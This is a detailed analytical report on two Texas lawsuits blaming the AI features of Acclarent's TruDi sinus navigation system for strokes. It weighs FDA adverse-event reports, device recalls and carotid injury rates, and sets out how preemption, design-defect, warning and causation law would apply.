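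With only eight early reports, chance could also have affected the size of the increase. If each report were an independent event, the data would be compatible with a true increase in the yearly rate of about 4.5-fold to 20-fold. Adjusting for fivefold growth in use would put the change in the rate per operation between slightly below 1-fold and about 4-fold, so that rate might not have increased.

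The proportion of reports that involved injuries hardly changed, from one in eight before the AI was added to roughly one in ten afterwards, though a single early injury is too few to show a trend. Growth in use could explain the similar proportions, because it would increase injuries and malfunctions alike, but so could a fault that made every kind of error more common.

### Other reasons for the increase

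The reports are in MAUDE, a public FDA database. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain problems, while health professionals and patients can report voluntarily, according to FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*. A hospital, a manufacturer and a patient may therefore each report the same operation. Reuters did not say whether it had removed duplicates from its TruDi count.

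Reporting habits also change. A manufacturer must report an injury if the information it receives reasonably suggests that its device may have contributed to it, which leaves room for judgement. A company that becomes more cautious will file more reports about the same number of problems. Lawsuits and recalls can lead people to report events they would otherwise have ignored.

FDA counts of reports on neurosurgical navigation systems, a much larger group of devices, fell from 3,480 in 2020 to 1,929 in 2022, then rose to 3,755 in 2024. A near-doubling in two years is therefore not unusual, but a ninefold rise is well outside that range.

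Even a real increase in errors per operation would not show that the AI was the cause, because the later reports cover every TruDi system in use after the launch, including any without the AI package and any on which the surgeon had left it off. A useful comparison would be between operations with and without TruSeg or TruPath on the same software version. Reuters did not say how many of the 100 reports mentioned either feature.

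### The reports on the two strokes

Reuters linked two of the injury reports to Ralph and Fernihough, but it did not give the report numbers, the filing dates or the names of those who filed them. It also did not report what the manufacturer concluded about either stroke. It quoted Integra rejecting the reports as evidence, but it did not quote any findings from an investigation.

The filing dates could affect how useful the reports are as evidence. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a serious injury after learning of it. If the manufacturer learned of Fernihough's injury the day it happened, from the Acclarent representative she alleges was present, its report was due by about 18 June 2023. A report from that time could record what people remembered before anyone had sued. A report on Ralph's stroke filed after she went to court in August 2023 might only repeat her petition.

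A manufacturer's conclusion of "no malfunction found" would be strong evidence for Acclarent if engineers had checked TruDi's log and compared the displayed positions with a later scan of the injury, but weak evidence if they had only confirmed that the system still worked afterwards. If they never received the log or the instrument, they might have been unable to determine a cause.

The FDA removes trade secrets and personal information from the public versions of reports, according to its *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, so descriptions of the software may be incomplete. The patient's age, sex and weight generally remain visible, and with the date of an operation, these can be enough to match a report to a known patient. The database shows the most recent information after a follow-up report arrives, so the current text may differ from what the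 manufacturer first wrote.

### Wrong positions on other navigation systems

Surgeons were reporting navigation errors before TruDi existed. The FDA warned about them in a 2017 notice covering systems for ear, nose and throat surgery and brain surgery. MassDevice reported that some of the errors had led to deaths or serious injuries. The FDA had not found any one system riskier than the others, according to a summary of the notice by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (2017). The FDA advised surgeons to repeat the landmark check throughout an operation and to stop relying on the system if they could not correct an error.

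Two studies of MAUDE reports found that imprecision was common across sinus navigation systems. *Image-Guided Surgical Device Failures in Functional Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covered 1,873 reports from 2016 to 2020. Imprecision was the most common malfunction, at 21.1%, and 55 reports (2.9%) involved harm to a patient. *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022) covered 1,857 events in 1,565 reports from 2018 to 2022. Imprecision accounted for 427 of the 1,834 device problems, second only to systems that did not work at all. The other 23 events were complications in patients, including 14 leaks of cerebrospinal fluid.

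The later study also found that the odds of a fluid leak were 16.5 times as high when a report described imprecision as when it described another device problem. This makes sense, since a surgeon knows to stop relying on a blank screen but may trust a misplaced marker and go through the thin bone below the brain. But the estimate comes from so few leaks that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 74. Leaks may also explain some of the reports of imprecision, because a surgeon who has caused a leak has a reason to look for an error in the navigation, and perhaps to blame it.

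These studies make it less likely that wrong positions on TruDi began with AI, but they do not rule out that AI made them more frequent. They also raise a different concern, because about 10% of TruDi's reports after the AI launch involved an injury, compared with 2.9% and 1.2% in the two studies.

More recent figures for ear, nose and throat navigation devices show a similar gap. Beudamed, a website that republishes FDA data, lists 420 reports from July 2024 to June 2026 and 414 from the preceding period. These 834 reports include 35 injuries, or about 4%. Measured against these totals, Reuters' figures for TruDi would be about 12% of the reports but 29% of the injuries.

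That comparison is rough. The two sets of figures cover slightly different dates, and Reuters counted injured people, not injury reports. Some competing systems also appear under the FDA's separate category for neurosurgical devices. Most importantly, TruDi's market share is unknown. If surgeons used it in 29% of these operations, its share of injuries would be as expected, and its low number of malfunction reports would be unusual. Other manufacturers may report more minor faults, which would make injuries a smaller part of their totals.

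### The September 2023 recall

Acclarent began recall Z-0127-2024 on 21 September 2023, four months after Fernihough's operation. The FDA entry covers 141 units running software version 2.3.1, when used with either of two models of the TruDi curette. The screen showed the curette's tip in the wrong place. According to the entry, the error could prolong surgery or lead to a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, impaired vision or damage to the base of the skull. The entry does not mention damage to the carotid artery. Version 2.3.2 of the software was supposed to fix the problem.

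The FDA put the recall in Class II, its middle category, which covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm or that have only a remote chance of causing serious harm. Until the recall ends, the FDA can revise its finding that a software design change was the cause.

This is the best public evidence that software could make TruDi misreport an instrument's position. The fault was in the 2.3 series, which included the AI features, so a software change made around the time those features were added, or later, did introduce a navigation error. The plaintiffs can cite this if anyone suggests that such an error was only theoretical. But the entry does not mention AI, and an ordinary programming mistake could have produced the same fault.

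The recall covered only one type of instrument, which suggests the mistake might have been in the software's data about that instrument. To draw a tip correctly, the software needs to know the instrument's shape and where the sensor sits in it. If engineers entered the wrong dimensions for the curette, the software would show its tip in the wrong place but draw everything else correctly. A fault in registration or magnetic tracking would probably have affected other instruments and required Acclarent to issue a wider recall.

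A surgeon performing a sinuplasty usually steers a guidewire or balloon device into the sinus, not a curette. To attribute either stroke to the error behind this recall alone, the plaintiff would have to show that Dean also used an affected curette, that the TruDi system was running version 2.3.1, and that the curette caused the injury. Reuters reported none of these things. The FDA entry also does not give the size or direction of the error, so even if a surgeon used the curette, the error might have been too small to matter or in a harmless direction.

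The curette fault is harder to link to Ralph's operation than to Fernihough's. Acclarent's manual for version 2.3 dates from March 2022, three months before Ralph's operation, and the Houston surgeons were using version 2.3 later that year. If Acclarent released 2.3.1, the affected version, after June 2022, the fault cannot have affected her. Fernihough's operation was closer to the recall, so 2.3.1 is more likely to have been in use by then.

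### Recalls of other TruDi parts

Four other recalls involved TruDi's accuracy, according to these pages on RegDataLab, a website that copies FDA recall records: *Z-0824-2020 Class II Terminated* (2020), *Z-0415-2022 Class II Ongoing* (2021), *Z-2507-2024 Class II Ongoing* (2024) and *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025).

| Recall began | Product | Units | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March 2019 | Suction instruments | 14 | Calibration faults made the screen show the tip's orientation wrongly |
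| 12 November 2021 | Suction instruments | 1,543 | Incorrect calibration could put accuracy outside the specification |
| 21 September 2023 | Software 2.3.1 with certain curettes | 141 | The screen showed the tip in the wrong place |
| 9 July 2024 | Suction instruments | 265 | Incorrect calibration could make the screen show the tip in the wrong place |
| 3 October 2025 | Multi Instrument Adapters | 1,198 | Accuracy could fall outside the specification with certain versions of the patient tracker |

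The 2019 recall shows that TruDi could display an instrument wrongly more than two years before it had AI. The 2021 recall is more closely connected to the injuries in the lawsuits, because RegDataLab's copy lists carotid artery damage as a possible harm if the surgeon did not notice the error. Acclarent had shipped the affected instruments to 39 states, including Texas. Surgeons often use suction during sinus surgery, so either plaintiff could reasonably ask whether Dean used one of these instruments and whether it came from a recalled lot.

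The 2021 recall also complicates the comparison of reports before and after the AI launch. Acclarent began the recall six weeks after announcing the AI software, so any reports it prompted would count as "after AI". The lot numbers appear to contain dates, from March 2019 to July 2021. If they do, all the recalled instruments predate the AI launch, and reports about them would have inflated the "after AI" count for a reason unrelated to AI.

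The October 2025 recall may be more relevant to a balloon operation than the curette recall because it involves adapters rather than a single surgical instrument. TruDi's navigated instruments and patient tracker connect to the system through adapters or cables, so a mismatch between an adapter and the tracker could affect any navigated instrument. The recall began more than two years after Fernihough's operation, and the record does not show when hospitals received the affected adapters. The plaintiffs would need the part numbers of the equipment in Dean's operating room to show that an affected adapter was used.

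Four of the five recalls in FDA's TPLC list for ear, nose and throat navigation devices concern TruDi, and the fifth concerns a Stryker product. This does not necessarily make TruDi the least reliable system on the market, because Acclarent and Integra may have been quicker than their competitors to look for faults or to tell customers about them.

Other AI devices have also been recalled. In a research letter published in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025, researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA authorising the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. The study is a reason to examine AI devices closely soon after they reach the market, but it does not help to explain either stroke. An AI device can be recalled for a fault unrelated to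 its AI, such as a bad cable, and the TruDi curette recall came more than three years after the FDA cleared V2.

### How often surgeons injure the carotid artery

If carotid injuries were fairly common in sinus surgery, two in one surgeon's practice would need no special explanation. The published rates mostly come from skull base surgery, in which surgeons go through the nose to reach tumours and other disease near the brain:

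- *Endoscopic Endonasal Skull Base Surgery Complication Avoidance* gives a range of 0.016% to 1%.
- *Management of Noncatastrophic Internal Carotid Artery Injury in Endoscopic Skull Base Surgery* gives 0% to 0.26%. Its senior author had seen four injuries to arteries of any kind in more than 1,000 operations.
- *Internal Carotid Injury during Skull Base Surgery* gives 0.12% to 1.1% for operations through the sphenoid sinus and 4% to 9% for more extensive ones, and warns that the true rates are probably substantially higher.

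These figures probably overstate the risk of a sinuplasty. A skull base surgeon may drill away bone beside the artery or peel a tumour off it, while a sinuplasty only widens a natural opening. Some of the risk still applies, because many injuries in skull base surgery happen while the surgeon is opening the sphenoid.

MAUDE cannot be used to calculate how often sinuplasty goes wrong either, because it does not record how many procedures went well. In a 2020 study described in ENTtoday's *What are the adverse events related to balloon sinuplasty (BSP)?*, Hur and colleagues searched the database for problems with sinuplasty devices and found four deaths around the time of the procedure. The patients died from meningitis, cardiopulmonary arrest, bleeding inside the skull and a seizure, and none of the deaths was clearly due to a technical error by the surgeon or the device.

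None of these sources compares carotid injuries with and without navigation. If the risk were 0.1% without navigation and navigation halved it, a study would need about 47,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also have to account for surgeons' tendency to use navigation in more difficult operations, which could make navigation look dangerous even if it helped.

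Some patients' anatomy puts them at risk however accurate the display is. *Anatomical Variants of Internal Carotid Artery*, a study of CT scans from 600 patients in Romania, found that the artery bulged into the sphenoid sinus in 58% and lacked a complete covering of bone in 52%. Other studies have found such gaps far less often, so the 52% figure probably depends on how the researchers defined a gap. The plaintiffs' own scans would be much more informative than these percentages.

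### Two strokes with the same surgeon

The normal rate of carotid injury is uncertain, so it is hard to judge whether the two strokes were a coincidence. If Dean had performed 500 comparable operations, each with a 1 in 1,000 risk of carotid injury, he would have had about a 9% chance of at least two injuries. If the risk were 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about 0.1%. Dean's actual number of operations is not public.

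Reuters described only two strokes among the TruDi reports, both after operations by Dean. If 100 surgeons had used TruDi equally often and strokes had occurred at random, there would be a 1% chance that both patients had the same surgeon. A software defect present in every TruDi system should have affected other surgeons' patients too. The pattern is therefore some evidence of a cause specific to Dean's practice, which could include a fault in the particular equipment he used.

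But this argument is weaker than the 1% figure makes it seem. Dean was a paid TruDi consultant and may have used the system much more than most surgeons, so more of his patients would have been exposed to any defect. He may also have been more likely to use the new AI features. Surgeons elsewhere may have injured arteries without anyone reporting it to the FDA, and because the argument rests on only two strokes, a third elsewhere would weaken it considerably.

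Logs from Dean's other operations could help distinguish between these explanations. If the same TruDi unit had repeatedly shown instruments in the wrong place, that would suggest a problem with the equipment or the registration. If the errors appeared only after a software update, the update would be the more likely cause, and engineers could test whether the AI contributed.

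## What the plaintiffs must prove under Texas and federal law

Ralph and Fernihough must prove that a defect in TruDi caused their strokes, not just that the system sometimes made errors. Federal law probably does not block either suit, and TruDi's FDA clearance probably does not create a legal presumption in the companies' favour. Texas law sets the harder requirements. To win a design-defect claim, each plaintiff must prove that a safer alternative design would have prevented her injury or greatly reduced its risk, and must present evidence linking the defect to the damaged artery. Even then, she could lose much of her award if the jury blames Dean for most of the harm.

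### Claims reported and claims available

Reuters quoted from both suits but did not list the legal claims in either. Mealey's described the Fort Worth suit, very probably Fernihough's, as a product-liability and negligence case. On the facts alleged, Texas law offers several possible claims:

| Claim | What the plaintiff must prove, besides causation | Sign of it in public reports |
|---|---|---|
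| Design defect | An unreasonably dangerous design and a safer alternative | The "arguably safer" allegation in one of the suits |
| Manufacturing defect | A unit that departed from its specifications | None |
| Failure to warn | A warning to the surgeon that was inadequate | Fernihough's allegation that Acclarent "knew or should have known" TruDi was unreliable |
| Negligence | Carelessness and, if the complaint is about design, a design defect | Mealey's description |
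| Breach of warranty | A sale, and a promise about the product that proved false | None |
| Gross negligence, for punitive damages | Actual awareness of an extreme risk | Fernihough's account of Dean's warning, though nobody has reported a claim for punitive damages |

A software fault is normally a design defect, because every copy of a version contains the same code. A single badly calibrated instrument would be a manufacturing defect, which a plaintiff can prove without showing that a safer alternative design existed. If Dean used one of the suction instruments that Acclarent recalled in 2021, the easiest claim to prove might be a manufacturing defect unrelated to the AI.

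A warranty claim looks unpromising. The Drug & Device Law Blog describes *Meredith*, a 2013 federal case in western Texas over a neuromonitoring device that allegedly malfunctioned during spinal surgery. The patient could not claim breach of warranty because the hospital had used the device on her but had not sold it to her. The same reasoning could apply to TruDi, whose workstation also stays in the operating room.

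The manufacturer in *Meredith* lost on a different point. The court held that the company was not a "health care provider" under the state's malpractice law. A Texas appeals court reached the same conclusion about most device companies, according to *Texas Court*, a report in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. So Acclarent probably can't demand the early expert report that a patient must serve when suing a doctor.

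A federal court may dismiss a claim early if the complaint gives too few facts to support it. In *Riddley v. Coopersurgical, Inc.* (2024), a woman sued because she became pregnant 13 years after surgeons closed her fallopian tubes with clips. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed her design and manufacturing claims before any exchange of evidence but let her claims for negligence and failure to warn continue. She could ask for permission to rewrite the dismissed claims.

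Fernihough sued in the same federal district. The passages Reuters quoted from her complaint describe Acclarent's conduct in detail, but they don't identify what went wrong with the software during her operation. The full complaint may do so. If it doesn't, her design claim is more vulnerable to challenge than her negligence claim.

### Whether federal law blocks the suits

Before Ralph sued, her lawyer worried about a preemption defence. Federal law bars states from imposing safety requirements that differ from, or add to, federal requirements for the same device, and a verdict that a design is defective counts as a state requirement. The defence therefore works only if the FDA had required something specific of the design, which usually depends on how the device reached the market.

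In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker part that the FDA had cleared through 510(k), the route TruDi later took. The US Supreme Court let the claims proceed because the FDA had only compared the device with an older one. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that federal law preempted a patient's claims over a balloon catheter that had burst in a coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval, a stricter route in which the FDA reviews evidence of safety and effectiveness and the manufacturer must keep almost exactly to the approved design.

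Premarket approval involves far more scrutiny than 510(k) review. In *Carolyn Lewis, et al. v. Johnson & Johnson, et al* (2014), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia repeated the estimate from *Lohr* that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a premarket approval and 20 on a 510(k) review. Those numbers are three decades old, but the legal distinction they supported still stands.

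Johnson & Johnson companies have lost this argument over other 510(k) devices. DePuy, which made hip implants, argued that it could not change an implant without the FDA's permission, so state law could not require a different design. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, in *In re DePuy Orthopaedics, Inc. Pinnacle Hip Implant Products Liability Litigation* (2016), rejected the argument because the FDA had never required a particular design for the implant.

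In *Lewis*, Ethicon, which then owned Acclarent, defended a surgical mesh by pointing to a premarket-approved suture made of the same material. The West Virginia court held that preemption depends on the whole device and the review it went through, so an approved component could not preempt claims about the mesh. The same reasoning would apply to any approved component inside TruDi.

The AI features make preemption even less likely. The FDA documents suggest that Acclarent added TruSeg and TruPath without a new clearance. If so, the agency had not reviewed them before either operation. Even a new clearance might not have changed much. Alexander Everhart, who studies device regulation at Washington University's medical school, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the FDA by citing earlier devices that had no AI.

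The plaintiffs could still face preemption if they argue that Acclarent wronged them by not seeking clearance for the AI. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients cannot sue a company under state law for deceiving the FDA, because policing such conduct is the agency's job. DePuy similarly argued that plaintiffs could not fault it for choosing 510(k) over premarket approval. The Northern District of Texas refused to let the company use the clearance process to avoid questions about that process. Ralph and Fernihough would run less risk of preemption by arguing that the AI was dangerous and using any lack of clearance only as background.

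### The Texas presumption for products that meet federal standards

FDA clearance might help Acclarent in another way. Section 82.008 of the Texas Civil Practice and Remedies Code presumes that a company is not liable for a product's design or labelling in either of two situations:

- The product complied with mandatory federal safety standards that governed the risk that allegedly caused the harm (part a).
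- A federal agency approved or licensed the product before sale, after full consideration of its risks and benefits, and the manufacturer followed all the required procedures (part c).

A plaintiff can overcome either presumption by proving that the federal standards or procedures were inadequate to protect the public. A company can also lose its protection by withholding relevant information from the government.

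Where the presumption applies, it can decide a case. In *American Honda Motor Co., Inc. v. Sarah Milburn*, a minivan crash had left Milburn, a passenger, quadriplegic. She had fastened a detachable seat belt without its lap portion. A jury blamed the belt's design, and the trial judge entered judgment for just under $26 million. The Texas Supreme Court reversed in an opinion by Justice Lehrmann, because federal rules expressly allowed that belt and Milburn had not proved the rules inadequate. Justice Devine dissented, objecting that the legislature had left it to juries to decide whether federal standards are adequate.

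TruDi has no obvious equivalent of the seat-belt rule. The 2 mm accuracy figure in the FDA summaries is the company's own specification, and no public document identifies a mandatory federal standard for navigation accuracy or AI-drawn labels. Part (a) is therefore of little help to Acclarent.

FDA guidance might not fill the gap. In *Linda Isaac v. C. R. Bard, Inc.*, a 2021 case in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, the manufacturer of a blood-clot filter relied on a 1999 guidance document about such filters. The magistrate judge recommended rejecting the argument, partly because a guidance document was not a binding standard.

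Part (c) is more contested. In *Lewis*, the West Virginia court applied Texas law and held that 510(k) clearance was neither approval nor a full consideration of risks and benefits. The magistrate judge in *Isaac* agreed, citing a similar 2015 ruling from the district where Fernihough has sued. Boranian (2021), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend device companies, criticised the *Isaac* recommendation, arguing that clearing a device means licensing it for sale.

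Boranian is right that a company cannot lawfully sell such a device without clearance, and "licensed" is a natural word for that. The FDA also saw accuracy tests for TruDi, so it reviewed more than paperwork comparing two products. But the statute requires full consideration of risks and benefits as well as a licence, and a finding that a device is equivalent to an older one does not obviously meet that requirement. Acclarent would have particular trouble meeting it for the AI if it launched the AI under V2's clearance, because the FDA could not have weighed the risks of features that its V2 file does not describe.

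None of these federal trial-court rulings binds the state judge in Ralph's case. Acclarent could ask the Dallas court to read part (c) more generously, and the Texas appeals courts would have the final say.

### A safer alternative to the design

In a Texas design claim, the plaintiff must prove that the design made the product unreasonably dangerous, considering its usefulness as well as its risks, that a safer alternative existed, as section 82.005 of the code requires, and that the defect caused the injury. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must still meet these requirements. The jury in *Milburn* decided only a negligence question, but the judge instructed it that Honda could not have been negligent unless the belt's design was defective.

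Acclarent might first argue that the plaintiffs cannot bring a design claim. An old rule called comment k protects products that nobody can make completely safe, such as some vaccines, if the maker prepares them properly and gives adequate warnings. In the DePuy litigation, the federal appeals court covering Texas refused to give medical implants blanket protection under this rule. Bexis (2023), another defence lawyer, complained that the court had disposed of the issue in less than two paragraphs. The judge in Fernihough's case must follow that decision, but the judge in Ralph's case need not. Even there, a rule about unavoidable danger is a poor fit for a navigation system whose software the company can update.

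The plaintiffs also need to identify the defect precisely. JD Supra's *20 questions to ask*, written by defence lawyers, stresses that a design defect must be a characteristic of the product, not an injury or a company's failure to test. By that standard, Fernihough's most striking allegations, of a rushed launch, a marketing motive and a low accuracy goal, describe Acclarent's conduct rather than a defect. She has to connect them to something in the software, such as a carotid label that TruSeg drew in the wrong place.

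The company's conduct matters more for punitive damages. Texas requires clear and convincing evidence that the company knew of an extreme risk and went ahead with conscious indifference to people's safety. In *Isaac*, the magistrate judge thought a jury should decide that question because there was evidence that managers had concluded the filter's tendency to move was an unacceptable risk but kept selling the filter without a warning. A specific written warning from Dean could have similar weight.

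One of the two suits alleges that TruDi was "arguably safer" before the AI was added. If that is true, the plaintiff appears to already have an alternative design, the version Acclarent was selling before autumn 2021.

That version easily meets the requirement that a safer alternative was economically and technologically feasible when the product left the company's control, because Acclarent had already sold it. The plaintiffs must also show that it would, in reasonable probability, have prevented or significantly reduced the risk of the injury in question without substantially impairing the product's usefulness, which is harder. Showing that it was safer for patients in general would not be enough if it would not have reduced the risk of Ralph's or Fernihough's injury.

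The older version helps only if the AI caused the error:

| What went wrong in the operation | Would TruDi without AI have been safer? |
|---|---|
| TruSeg mislabelled the artery, and Dean relied on the label | Probably, if he would have checked the scan himself |
| TruSeg's alert failed, and Dean took silence as a sign of safety | Possibly, because he would not have expected an alert |
| TruPath drew a dangerous route, and Dean followed it | Probably |
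| The update that added the AI introduced a tracking bug | Yes |
| Poor registration misplaced the marker | No, because the older version used the same method |
| Dean misread an accurate screen | No |

The plaintiffs' account does not fit this test well. They allege that TruDi misinformed Dean about the position of his instruments. If the tracking method was the same before and after the AI was added, as the FDA summaries indicate, the older version would have made the same mistake, and the plaintiffs could not use it to prove their design claim. They would need a different alternative, perhaps a system that would not navigate until the surgeon had checked a landmark near the sphenoid. They could still sue over a tracking error without blaming AI.

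Acclarent could also argue that TruDi without AI is a different product. Texas law does not let a plaintiff offer a substantially different product as the alternative. The Texas Supreme Court said in *Caterpillar v. Shears* (1995) that adding two wheels and a cab to a motorcycle would make it safer, but it would no longer be a motorcycle.

The argument that the older version is a substantially different product looks weak for TruDi. In *Isaac*, the plaintiff proposed an older filter from the same manufacturer as the alternative. The company objected that the older filter was permanent and the newer one retrievable, but it had marketed the newer one for permanent use too, so the magistrate judge left the question to a jury. TruDi served the same purpose before and after AI was added. Its makers also told the FDA in 2023 that V3, with segmentation and path display, was substantially equivalent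 to V2. Substantial equivalence has a different meaning in FDA law, but after relying on it, the makers would find it awkward to call the two versions substantially different products.

The AI's usefulness is a better argument for the defence. Alerts near the eyes and brain might prevent injuries, and a version without them would lose that benefit. A jury would have to compare the injuries that accurate labels prevent with those that wrong labels cause, and no public study has measured either. The plaintiffs could avoid this comparison by proposing a design that keeps the AI but improves it, for instance by having TruSeg show how certain it is of each label. They would need an expert to testify that this was achievable in 2021.

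To test their theory, Milburn's lawyers asked 53 volunteers to fasten the detachable belt, and 50 did it wrong. Honda's representative testified that the company had not run such a study because the belt was established technology. Acclarent could not give that reason for software it had advertised as its first with AI. An equivalent test would measure how close surgeons came to the carotid when operating on models or cadavers with and without TruSeg, including when TruSeg's label was deliberately wrong.

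### Warnings to a surgeon who may already have known

For most medical products, the manufacturer has to warn the doctor, who then decides what to tell the patient. Under this learned intermediary rule, a patient who claims a warning was inadequate must prove that a better one would have reached her doctor and changed either the treatment or what the doctor told her about the risks.

Isaac lost her warning claim on this point because she could not get testimony or a written statement from the doctor who implanted her filter. Her expert said a reasonable doctor who knew the risks would have chosen something else. The magistrate judge held that this was not enough, because the claim depends on what her own doctor would have read and done. Ralph's attempt to compel evidence from Dean therefore matters to any warning claim, as well as to the question of what was on the screen.

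The allegation that best shows Acclarent knew of the risk is that Dean, Fernihough's surgeon, warned the company about it. But that allegation also suggests that Dean knew of the risk himself. If he already knew that the AI could mislabel the artery, a notice from Acclarent telling him so would have changed nothing, and Fernihough's warning claim would fail.

Fernihough could answer that Acclarent knew more than Dean did. He may have seen a problem in a prototype without seeing the test results or other surgeons' complaints, and Acclarent may have assured him that it had fixed the problem. What he knew when he gave the warning matters less than what he believed on the morning of 19 May 2023. Her claim would survive on that point if Dean testified that, had he seen the company's data, he would have turned the AI off or told her about the risk.

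The consulting fees might weaken the learned intermediary rule, which assumes that a doctor exercises independent judgement. Dean received more than $550,000 from Acclarent, and Ralph's lawyer alleged before the Tarrant County judge that he was "the highest paid consultant and researcher for Acclarent", according to Walker. In the DePuy litigation, the Northern District of Texas treated surgeons' financial ties to the manufacturer as relevant to whether the rule applied. One surgeon had received thousands of dollars from DePuy, which listed him as a "Key DePuy Surgeon".

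That order may help less than it seems to. In 2018, the appeals court threw out two patients' failure-to-warn verdicts because their surgeons had not testified and no other evidence showed that the surgeons had read the company's warnings. A plaintiff would therefore be taking a risk by relying on the payments alone.

Acclarent can also argue that its warnings were adequate. In its manual, it told surgeons to keep checking the instrument's location by their usual methods and not to push against unexplained resistance. The plaintiffs' best reply is that surgeons cannot learn from this general advice how often a label is wrong, or whether the absence of an alert near the carotid means the instrument is in a safe position or only that the software has not labelled the artery.

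### From the AI to the stroke

Texas requires a "producing cause", meaning a substantial factor in bringing about the injury without which it would not have happened. To blame the AI, each plaintiff has to establish five links:

| Link | Evidence that could establish it | Explanation that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Dean had TruSeg or TruPath on | The log, the software version and testimony from people in the room | The features were absent or switched off |
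| The AI produced a wrong label, alert or path, or disrupted the tracking | The saved scan, the log and the software itself | The output was correct, or the error came from registration |
| Dean relied on it | His testimony and his notes | He was following the endoscope or his own reading of the scan |
| The reliance led him to injure the artery | A later scan of the injury, compared with the log | The bone was weak, or the balloon slipped |
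| The arterial injury caused the stroke | Brain and blood-vessel imaging | The clot came from somewhere else |

All five links together can be unlikely even if each one is likely. If each link had an 85% chance of being true once the earlier ones were established, the chance that all five were true would be 44%, below the "more likely than not" standard a civil plaintiff must meet. The last two links look the easiest to establish if the injury and the stroke both appear on scans. If those two were certain, the chance would rise to 61%. Juries don't multiply probabilities, but the arithmetic suggests that the plaintiffs' effort belongs on the first three links, none of which is established by public evidence.

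The plaintiffs will need several experts, because few jurors can judge the medical and technical questions from experience. A doctor who treats blood vessels of the brain would connect the injury to the stroke. A software engineer would explain the error. A sinus surgeon would tell the jury whether a careful surgeon could have relied on the display.

None of the plaintiffs has to prove that TruDi was the only cause of injury. In *Isaac*, the patient's expert admitted that he could not say how much of her pain came from the filter and how much from an earlier car accident. The magistrate judge still thought his opinion sufficient, since an injury can have more than one cause. But experts can't ignore other possible causes. In *du Pont v. Robinson* (1995), the Texas Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of an expert who blamed a fungicide for damaged pecan trees without ruling out other causes.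 An engineer who testified about TruSeg without considering registration, the patient's anatomy and Dean's technique would face the same objection.

To show a tracking error, an expert would find the damaged part of the artery on a scan made after the operation and locate the same spot on the earlier scan that TruDi used. The log should then show where the screen placed the instrument's tip as Dean worked there. If the screen never placed the tip within 5 mm of the damage, either the displayed position was wrong or something else injured the artery. If the screen placed the tip right at the damaged spot, TruDi had tracked it correctly. The times must also match, because an error that appeared after the injury could not have caused it.

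A labelling error could be easier to demonstrate. An engineer could load the original scan into the same software version and see what TruSeg draws. If it repeatedly left out the carotid or put it in the wrong place, the jury could see the mistake. That test would work without the log if someone had kept the scan and the software, and if Dean had not edited the labels by hand. The test would not prove that he had used TruSeg in the operation.

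### What a jury could hear about other incidents and the FDA

The plaintiffs will want to tell the jury about the other reports on TruDi. In *Nissan Motor Co. v. Armstrong* (2004), a driver blamed a crash on unintended acceleration, and the trial judge admitted evidence of hundreds of other complaints. The Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial, holding that other incidents must be reasonably similar to the plaintiff's and that a large number of complaints does not prove a defect.

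The plaintiffs would have difficulty showing that most of the TruDi reports meet that standard. A leak of spinal fluid after a curette error has little in common with a carotid injury in a balloon operation. A report of a wrongly displayed balloon tip in the sphenoid sinus, on the same software version, would be a much closer match. Federal judges apply a similar test, so the plaintiffs would have to choose a few comparable incidents instead of citing the total of 100.

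Plaintiffs can also use reports to show that the company knew of a problem. The incidents may then not need to be as similar to the plaintiff's case, but the company must have received the reports before the operation. Ralph had surgery before Fernihough, so she would have fewer reports to use. A federal statute keeps doctors' voluntary reports and most hospital reports out of private lawsuits unless the person who made the report knew it was false. It doesn't protect manufacturers' reports in the same way.

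Evidence of the FDA's clearance may be just as hard to get before a jury. In *Lewis*, the West Virginia court excluded evidence of 510(k) clearance because jurors might think it settled whether the mesh was safe. The court also excluded evidence of whether the FDA had taken enforcement action. Ethicon objected, although it had argued in another case that jurors might give an FDA decision too much weight.

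In *Admissibility Hurdles for 510(k) Evidence in Medical Device Litigation*, Simpson and Hampton argue from the defence side that juries should hear 510(k) evidence, because compliance with regulations normally bears on whether a product is defective. They acknowledge that plaintiffs have had growing success in getting it excluded. Exclusion would prevent Acclarent from telling the jury that the FDA had cleared the TruDi system, but it could also hurt the plaintiffs, Ralph and Fernihough, who might be unable to say that nobody at the FDA had reviewed the AI.

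The two courts could treat recall letters differently. The Texas rules of evidence allow a manufacturer's written notice of a defect to a purchaser to be used against the manufacturer as evidence of that defect. The federal rules, which govern Fernihough's case, have no such provision and generally exclude later repairs as proof of a defect. In Dallas, Ralph would still have to show that a recall concerned equipment Dean had used. Because the Texas provision applies to manufacturers, Acclarent could also object that it was only the distributor.

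### How a jury would divide the blame

Texas juries assign each responsible person a percentage of the fault. They can include someone the plaintiff has not sued if a defendant formally names that person as a responsible third party and offers enough evidence of fault. Dean is probably not a defendant in either suit, but the companies could still ask the jury to assign him a share of the fault. They would ordinarily need a medical expert to testify that his care fell below the standard of a reasonable surgeon.

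The percentages determine who pays. A defendant generally pays only its own share, but one with more than 50% of the fault can be liable for all the damages. In *Milburn*, the jury had assigned 63% to Honda, 32% to the driver and 5% to the passenger, so the trial judge made Honda liable for everything except the passenger's share and the amounts credited for her settlements. Suppose a jury awards $10 million, the patient is blameless, nobody has settled and Dean is not a defendant:

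| Fault | What the patient could collect |
|---|---|
| Acclarent 51%, Dean 49% | $10 million from Acclarent |
| Acclarent 50%, Dean 50% | $5 million from Acclarent |
| Acclarent 20%, Dean 80% | $2 million from Acclarent |
| Acclarent 30%, Biosense Webster 30%, Dean 40% | $3 million from each company |

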